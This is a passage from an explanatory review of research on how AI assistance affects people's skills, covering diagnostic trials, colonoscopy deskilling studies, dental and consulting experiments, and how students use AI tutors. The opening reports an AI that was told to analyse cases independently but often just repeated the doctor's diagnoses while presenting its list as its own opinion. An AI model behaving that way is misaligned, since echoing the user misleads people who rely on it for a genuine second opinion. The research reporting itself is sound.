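The researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it often failed to do so. They checked 29 sessions in which the doctor had answered first, and in 48% of them the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI wrote lists for the same cases without seeing any answers, only 3% of them included all three of the doctor's diagnoses.

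Everett and colleagues chose this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and it covers only two of the six cases. But the gap is very large, at 14 of 29 sessions against one. They ran the trial in the winter of 2024–25, and current models may be less easily influenced.

This is a problem for anyone who tries first and then asks for critique. A doctor who comes to suspect pneumonia without help and then tells the AI may feel reassured to see pneumonia on its list, when the AI has only repeated the suggestion and not given an independent second opinion.

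One way around this is to give the AI only the case, in a fresh chat, and show it one's own answer later.

### Sticking with a first opinion

People can also stick to their own first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read 40 X-rays of dogs and record which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI estimated how likely each finding was. Some radiologists saw these estimates with the X-ray, while others had to record a provisional answer first.

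The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds when the AI disagreed. Their final answers matched the AI's less often than those of the radiologists who saw its estimates immediately, whether it was right or wrong. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists overall, so those who ignored it missed some useful corrections. Those who saw its estimates immediately were only marginally more accurate, because they also accepted its mistakes. The AI had hardly any such influence on judgments about findings that could threaten the animal's life.

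The radiologists who had committed to an answer first were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They seldom acted on the warning that a disagreement gives.

The doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues were much more willing to revise their answers. Of the 43 who answered first, 14 asked the AI no questions after reading its analysis, yet all of them changed something in their answers. In the answer-first group as a whole, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after revision in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

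One likely reason is that their AI gave arguments, whereas the radiologists saw only a percentage beside each finding. A doctor can weigh an argument that a symptom doesn't fit the diagnosis, but can do little with "70%" except accept or reject it. The radiologists also had 33 findings to review on every X-ray, which may have discouraged them from reconsidering any of them. No one has tested either explanation, and Fogliato and colleagues did not measure the radiologists' later unaided skill either.

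### Colonoscopy without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera passes them, so a doctor using such a system can't finish searching alone before seeing its suggestions.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that began using such a system in late 2021. The doctors had 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the system was introduced, the appointment date determined whether it was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after.

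The share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone would seldom produce such a drop (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Higher detection rates are associated with fewer later cancers, so a drop of this size could harm patients. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

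This was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see people on their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the records lack a reason for the examination in over a third of cases.

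The results with the AI switched on also raise doubts. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a slightly lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Randomised trials have usually found that such systems increase detection. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI. But a change in patients would also lower detection with and without AI.

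Most of the drop came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. A rough calculation suggests the overall drop would have been 2 points instead of 6 if the women's rate had held steady. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge when discussing the clinics with the highest rates.

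If the effect is real, the doctors may have been paying less attention, since people with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an experiment by Troya and colleagues, who found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who get used to waiting for the marker might search less carefully when there isn't one.

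In a second letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that such a change can be reasonable. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on other parts, such as making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel. They consider this dangerous only if doctors can no longer cope when the AI is missing or wrong. In reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials.

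### A later trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication so far. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. In the Norwegian trial, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, while using it, and after they stopped. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

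The table compares the two studies. The Polish figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found an adenoma, and the Norwegian figures are the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
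| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors in Norway did about as well after using AI as before. Their results don't rule out a fall of about 5 percentage points, which would be a smaller loss than the one in Poland. The AI had not helped them much, so they may not have come to depend on it.

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Afterwards, their detection rate seemed to stay a little above its starting level, but they were also seeing older patients, who have more polyps. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for this and other differences, hardly any gain remained. Three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

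Timing may explain why the studies disagree. The Polish doctors still used AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the system, which would fit a change in attention better than a lasting loss of skill. However, the Norwegian trial had no comparison group without AI, and it lasted long enough for the less experienced doctors to improve through ordinary practice.

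A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors at a single centre for three years. It analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies and found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved at unaided detection, while those who started with low rates stayed about the same. As before, doctors could have improved over three years even if AI had not been introduced, and the research team included developers of the AI system.

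*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, treats the Polish result as a signal, meaning a finding from a single study or weak design that still needs confirmation. That seems about right. The Norwegian and single-centre results make a large, lasting loss less likely, but no study has compared similar doctors with and without AI over the same period.

### Learning to read X-rays

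In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026), 79 students at two Saudi dental schools learned to judge how deeply decay had spread between teeth. They had completed their basic X-ray courses. After a first test, the researchers randomly assigned them to a one-hour lesson with or without AI.

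Both groups had the same teacher and studied the same 20 X-rays. The AI group saw each X-ray in two versions side by side, one plain and one with the software's coloured markings on possible decay. The next day, everyone graded 60 tooth surfaces on new X-rays without AI. Students who had trained with AI got 27.7 right on average, and the others got 27.4.

The AI therefore made no detectable difference to unaided skill. But the hour-long lesson seems to have taught neither group anything, since both had scored slightly higher on the first test (30.0 and 28.8). This makes it hard to tell whether AI would have helped or harmed a lesson that worked. The experiment was also small, and its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 SD to a gain of nearly 0.5 SD. That range includes most of the effects found in other experiments on AI and learning.

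Alkattan and colleagues conclude that training with AI made students more efficient, because the AI group finished the second test three minutes sooner than the other group. But the AI group had also been about two and a half minutes faster on the first test, so both groups sped up by about the same amount.

Other studies of trainees had different results. Alkattan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ayan and colleagues in which students with no X-ray training learned to spot tooth decay better with AI, and one by Schropp and colleagues that found no difference. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. The study compared only six doctors, so ordinary differences in ability could easily produce that result.

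None of these studies had trainees commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A dental teacher could easily do this by having students grade the plain X-ray before showing them the coloured version.

### Consultants doing data science

Outside medicine, an experiment at Boston Consulting Group shows how much assisted performance can exceed learning. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants data science problems that were too technical for their usual work. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks, with 90 minutes per task. One task was to build a model that predicted the results of international football matches.

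The researchers randomly gave half of the consultants ChatGPT with GPT-4 and a short course in using it. The others got a course in using Google and websites where programmers answer each other's questions. The researchers had designed the tasks to make ChatGPT fail if consultants simply handed them over, so the consultants had to contribute something themselves.

Among the 487 people who finished both tasks, those with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction than those without it. On coding, they came close to the company's own data scientists, who had worked without AI. Everyone then worked without ChatGPT to answer technical questions related to the tasks, and the consultants who had used it earlier did no better than the others.

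In an article for Fortune (2024), members of the team write that ChatGPT had "augmented" these consultants but had not "reskilled" them. Most of the consultants never had the skill, so they had not lost it. Their very large lead over colleagues who had worked without ChatGPT disappeared, but they did no worse than those colleagues, unlike the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

The consultants with ChatGPT also became worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve. They overestimated it, which could make them less likely to check its answers.

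Wiles and colleagues did not ask anyone to try the tasks before using ChatGPT. They also did not ask the consultants to learn, and people under time pressure had little reason to study the code that ChatGPT wrote. The experiment shows that using AI to produce good work is not enough to build skill, even when the work requires some thought.

### Reasoning first and "AI-off" sessions

Medical educators have responded to such concerns with a sequence similar to the generate-then-critique workflow. In Vaishya and Vaish's version, a trainee surgeon reasons alone, sees the AI's recommendation, compares it with their own reasoning, looks for weaknesses in the AI's reasoning and then decides.

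For example, a trainee planning treatment for a complicated fracture near a joint would read the scans, examine the patient, classify the fracture and write a treatment plan before opening the AI. After reading the AI's plan, the trainee would have to explain what it added and where it might be wrong. Supervisors would mark that explanation, so a trainee who disagreed with the AI for a good reason could score higher than one who agreed without understanding why.

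Vaishya and Vaish also propose regular "AI-off" sessions, in which trainees handle case discussions, emergency assessments or surgical plans without AI. They cite falling detection rates in colonoscopy as evidence of the danger, but do not mention the Norwegian trial. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for doctors learning colonoscopy. Van de Sande and colleagues extend the idea to qualified staff and suggest that hospitals separately track performance with and without AI.

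*When AI Becomes the First Consultant* (Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez, 2026) recommends almost the same order for medical students. They would identify the important symptoms, list possible diagnoses and justify them before consulting the AI, then note where it agreed and where it did not. The paper calls its approaches "conceptual rather than experimentally validated", and Vaishya and Vaish's sequence has not been experimentally validated either.

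Experiments on whether the person or the AI should answer first suggest some changes to the try-first approach. The AI should analyse the case before it receives the trainee's answer, or it may repeat that answer. The AI should also give reasons, and the trainee should have to respond to each disagreement, because the radiologists who recorded their own judgement first mostly ignored the AI's output when it was only a percentage.

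Going first may also lead to worse decisions. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who began with their own. If that result holds in real clinics, a doctor treating a patient might have a reason to consult the AI early. Teachers can avoid this conflict between training and patient care by having trainees practise on old cases, where a worse first answer harms nobody.

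It is also unclear how much AI-off time would help. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI in the months after it arrived, so if they did lose skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. But in ordinary practice, a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out. An AI-off session could include that feedback, for example by having trainees mark growths on a recorded colonoscopy and then showing them the ones they missed.

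## Retesting without AI, and whether people keep to the practice

People who usually work with AI can occasionally work without it to see what they can still do alone. This retest measures their skill and gives them practice. Researchers have fairly good evidence that AI users need the measurement, because these users often misjudge their own ability. Researchers have hardly tested how much the practice helps.

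Any such routine also depends on people keeping to it. Records of how students use AI suggest that many follow only part of the usual advice. Some ask for answers before attempting anything, while others make an attempt but don't use the AI for feedback.

### What an assisted score hides

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 American adults solved logic puzzles for about an hour. In each puzzle, they used five clues to work out the order of six objects. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then had a 20-minute session in which two-thirds of them could ask a simulated AI for help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the person's score by a fraction of a point.

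In the final session, the 49 people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, and the 75 who had not asked placed 3.86. The researchers do not report whether chance could explain the gap. Of the 75 who never asked, 42 had no AI to ask and 33 chose not to. People who found the puzzles hard also had more reason to pay for help, and might have done worse in the final session anyway.

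The researchers did randomly assign how many points people lost for each request for help. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request took away 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another. Between the first session and the last, people's speed rose by 1.32 objects a minute in the 0.1-point group, 1.66 in the 0.18-point group and 1.95 among people without AI. These differences could easily be due to chance, although their order is what one would expect if easy help gets in the way of practice. The clearest sign of harm is that the 0.1-point group later took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people without AI (p = 0.01). The 0.1-point group was just as accurate, however, and the 0.18-point group was no slower than people without AI.

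Because people chose whether to ask for help, the researchers built a statistical model that estimated each person's starting ability from their speed and accuracy in the first session. In this model, people who spent a larger share of their time on each puzzle working alone before asking for help improved more later. The number of requests made no difference.

The statistical model can adjust for ability but not for patience or interest, which could make someone both work alone for longer and improve more, so the researchers call the relationship an association. When they added the price of help to the model, the relationship became slightly weaker and could have been due to chance.

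The experiment is more convincing as evidence that scores achieved with AI can overstate what people can do alone. The researchers used everyone's speed in the middle session to predict their speed in the last one. People who had asked for help did 0.22 objects a minute worse than predicted, and the others did 0.15 better. If two people had done equally well in the middle session, the one who had used AI would tend to be about a tenth slower alone. This is unsurprising, since the AI had placed some of the objects. But a manager who sees only finished work may not know how much of it the AI did.

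### Misjudging one's own skill

Retests are needed partly because people can misjudge how much they have learned. Students in the Turkish school who had used the plain chat did worse on the exam without realising it. In the Othello experiment, players' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to what they had gained from it.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that in an Aalto University experiment with law-school admission questions, AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4. They were judging work they had done with AI, so some may have overestimated the AI rather than themselves. Either mistake could lead someone to skip practice they needed.

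*A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which people who rely on external tools come to believe they know more than they do, partly because they mistake information from the tool for their own knowledge. It also suggests that AI might make this worse, because fluent, instant answers remove the difficulty that normally helps people notice they have not understood something.

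People can check their judgement by writing down the score they expect before each retest. A learner who expects to solve eight out of ten fraction problems but solves five finds out that they need practice and that they should not trust their feeling of being ready.

### Choosing what to test

A single low score is weak evidence that someone has lost a skill. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of solving each problem, and takes a ten-problem test in January and another in June. Even if their skill has not changed, they will score at least two points lower in June about a quarter of the time. Detecting a gradual decline requires longer tests or the combined results of several tests.

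Scores can also rise because people get used to a test. In about an hour, the puzzle solvers who never asked for help went from 2.03 to 3.86 correct objects a minute. Someone who repeats the same kind of test every month could improve at the test while losing related skills it does not cover.

The choice of task can matter a lot when retesting a skill. In a 2014 study of airline pilots, Casner and colleagues found that the pilots' hand-flying had held up much better than their performance on mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. A test of how steadily they could hold a course would therefore have missed most of the decline. Similarly, a programmer who checks only that they can still write a short function might not notice that they have become worse at working out why a large program fails.

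Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people might keep some skills by thinking along with a machine while it works.

### Retests as practice

An unaided retest makes people recall what they have learned, and retrieval practice improved memory in experiments without AI. Regular retests should therefore help AI users keep their skills. The proposals for AI-off sessions in medicine rest on the same assumption.

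In experiments on AI and learning, researchers usually measure the result by giving every group the same test without AI. When every group takes the test, the experiment cannot show how much taking it contributes to people's skill.

Davis and Kumar (2026), in *Investigating the Retrieval Effect with and without AI Support*, registered a trial on a related question. It split 141 students in an introductory economics course at Virginia Tech into three equal groups. In a single class, one group spent about 20 minutes answering practice questions on the previous lesson in a locked browser that blocked AI. Another answered the same questions with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot available. The third read about an unrelated topic and answered a question on it.

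After a five-minute lecture on something else, all three groups had about 15 minutes for a graded exercise without AI. Davis and Kumar also planned to compare the students' midterm scores on the same topic, to see whether any effect lasted. The registry entry, last updated in May 2026, lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results.

If students with Copilot do worse than those who practised alone, that will suggest that AI can make retrieval practice less effective, presumably because students look up answers they could have tried to remember. The reverse result would suggest that the AI's explanations made up for this. But the trial was designed to detect differences of about 0.39 SD or more, so it could miss an effect as large as the plain chat's effect in the Turkish school. Because every group takes the unaided exercise, the trial also cannot show whether people who normally use AI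 benefit from such exercises.

The physics trial by Dai and colleagues came closer to scheduling retests, because two of its groups had to revisit their homework mistakes twice. The weakest students seemed to gain about as much without AI hints as with them, so repeating the problems may have helped more than the AI did. But these students did not otherwise use AI for their homework, so the trial does not show whether retests can offset regular AI use.

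A better study would recruit people who already use AI for most of their work and ask a randomly chosen group of them to do one task a week without it. The others would spend the same extra time practising with AI, since any additional practice might help. After six months, everyone would take a test they had not seen before, without AI.

### When people have to decide first

Most experiments that found a benefit from trying first used software to enforce it. In Akgun and Toker's study, students had to answer five questions before they could open ChatGPT. Without such software, people can skip the attempt when they are tired or busy, so it matters whether they find the extra step tolerable.

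Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 American adults to make photographed meals healthier by finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replacing it with something that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it identified the right ingredient only 75% of the time. For example, it might fail to recognise the rice in a photograph and suggest replacing the carrots.

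Buçinca and colleagues showed some people the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing it. The researchers combined these three designs in their main analysis and found no significant differences between them, so the results do not show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

| When the AI was wrong, people... | Suggestion shown immediately | Own choice, wait or click first | No AI |
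|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the ingredient it suggested replacing | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

The stricter designs reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still found the right ingredient much less often than people without AI. Across all the meals, the stricter designs made no difference to how often people found the right ingredient. They probably also led people to reject some good suggestions.

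Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between reducing overreliance and pleasing users, but they have only modest evidence that people disliked the stricter designs. People rated those designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the others. They were also slightly less inclined to want to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but that difference could be due to chance.

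The preference was clear only among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, and their decisions also improved the most. If they already tended to think before accepting a suggestion, they may have found the delays patronising. The experiment lasted about 15 minutes and did not measure learning, so it cannot show whether people would tolerate such a design for months or get better at the task.

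### What people say they do

Surveys give some idea of how often people try first when they don't have to. In KPMG's 2025 survey of 684 Canadian students, 45% said their first instinct when they got an assignment was to use AI (Consulting.ca, *Students’ reliance on AI attacking critical thinking, KPMG survey finds*, 2025). *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) quotes KPMG's full wording, which contrasts this with "writing the first draft themselves".

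A student's first instinct doesn't show what they go on to do. Some of these students may think of AI first and still write their own draft, and some of the other 55% may turn to AI after a minute of staring at a blank page. A student who asks AI for a finished essay and one who asks it to explain the assignment would also give the same answer to this question.

According to HR Reporter's *Super-employees, or super-unskilled?*, 71% of students in KPMG's survey said their grades had improved after they started using AI, but 66% said they were not learning or retaining as much. Better marks and less learning can occur together, as they did for the Turkish students who practised with the plain chat. But KPMG did not test the students, and the experiments found that students' beliefs about their own learning are unreliable.

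The answers also depend on what the survey asks, and the same survey can support an alarming story or a cheerful one. In KPMG's *Majority of students use AI but educators sound alarm* (2026), 51% of students said their critical thinking had deteriorated since they started using AI, while 81% said it had helped them understand course material.

Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Trusting the AI may make people stop checking it, or people who check carefully may find more mistakes and therefore trust it less. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations or show whether anyone's ability had changed.

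### What people do

People do not always describe their AI use correctly, even right after a task. The researchers in the logic-puzzle study excluded eight of their original 150 participants because those participants' accounts of their AI use contradicted the software's records.

People may also fail to notice how heavily they relied on AI. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens and keystrokes of 40 freelance software developers as they built a small web application. The developers had either one hour or four, and could use any AI tools they liked. An AI estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without help. If a task would have taken ten steps but took six with AI, the developer had offloaded 40% of it.

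Developers with one hour offloaded 45% on average, and those with four hours offloaded 31%, but both groups rated the work almost equally demanding mentally. These percentages are only as accurate as the AI's guesses about work that nobody did, though the difference fits other evidence that people rely on AI more when they are short of time. Someone who plans to try first may therefore abandon the plan under a deadline without feeling much difference.

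In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from 500 conversations between students and AI on four university courses. Teachers had intended several of the tools to guide students with questions and hints, but students mainly used them to get answers. Where the tools were optional, students turned to them around exams, and 59% of one semester's interactions fell in a single week. Where AI was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

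We can't tell from chat records like these whether an attempt came first, because a student who pastes in a question may already have spent an hour on it. Kobler and colleagues also compared courses that differed in many ways, so their results cannot show that making a tool optional caused students to use it differently.

### Trying first and then ignoring the critic

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found almost the opposite problem. In a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly assigned some year groups to practise maths on Khan Academy, an online learning site, during their regular remedial lessons. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, could ask questions and give hints but was set up not to give answers. Pupils could open it with one click while working on a problem.

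The researchers matched the messages of 563 pupils with records of their exercises. Nearly all the pupils (96%) used Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil messaged the AI in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake.

Their messages seldom involved much explanation. The examples below are the researchers' paraphrases, apart from the suggested request.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
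|---|---|---|
| Short answer to the tutor's question | 39.4% | "2 rectangles" |
| Click on a suggested request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| Maths question or step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal reply or request for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the maths | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

Oreopoulos and Low point out that short answers are not necessarily a sign of laziness, because a tutor that asks questions invites them. But only about one message in seven contained the kind of thinking aloud that was associated with better play in the Othello experiment.

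Pupils assigned to Khan Academy with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 to 0.08 SD more in maths over a school year than pupils who had their usual remedial lessons. Other research suggests that practice on Khan Academy without AI would produce about the same gain. Because pupils used Khanmigo so little, the trial is better evidence of whether they wanted its help than of how much they would have learned from it.

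Making the tutor easier to reach did not seem to change this. In January 2026, Khan Academy began opening the chat automatically when a page loaded, and the researchers detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it. They did not randomise this change, but the result suggests that the extra click was not the main obstacle. Pupils may have preferred to move on to the next problem, or not known what to ask. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of a different AI tutoring program, in which pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although their schools expected two 30-minute sessions.

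Pupils are much more willing to use AI that removes work. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) gives further figures from Strömberg and colleagues' study of about 27,000 pupils in Chinese secondary schools. Around 80% started using AI between 2023 and 2025, and after five months about half of these were having it do all their homework. Asking for the answer takes less work than finishing a task alone, and asking for critique after an attempt takes more. A person following the usual advice therefore has to resist an easier option twice, first asking for the answer and then stopping after the attempt.

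The easier option may also look better than it is. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate how much AI helps them with simple tasks and underestimate how often people use it for such tasks. They misjudged both the time AI would save and how hard the tasks would be without it. Using AI made these misjudgements worse and made people more likely to use it again. Occasionally doing a task without AI might correct the misjudgements by showing people how long the work takes.
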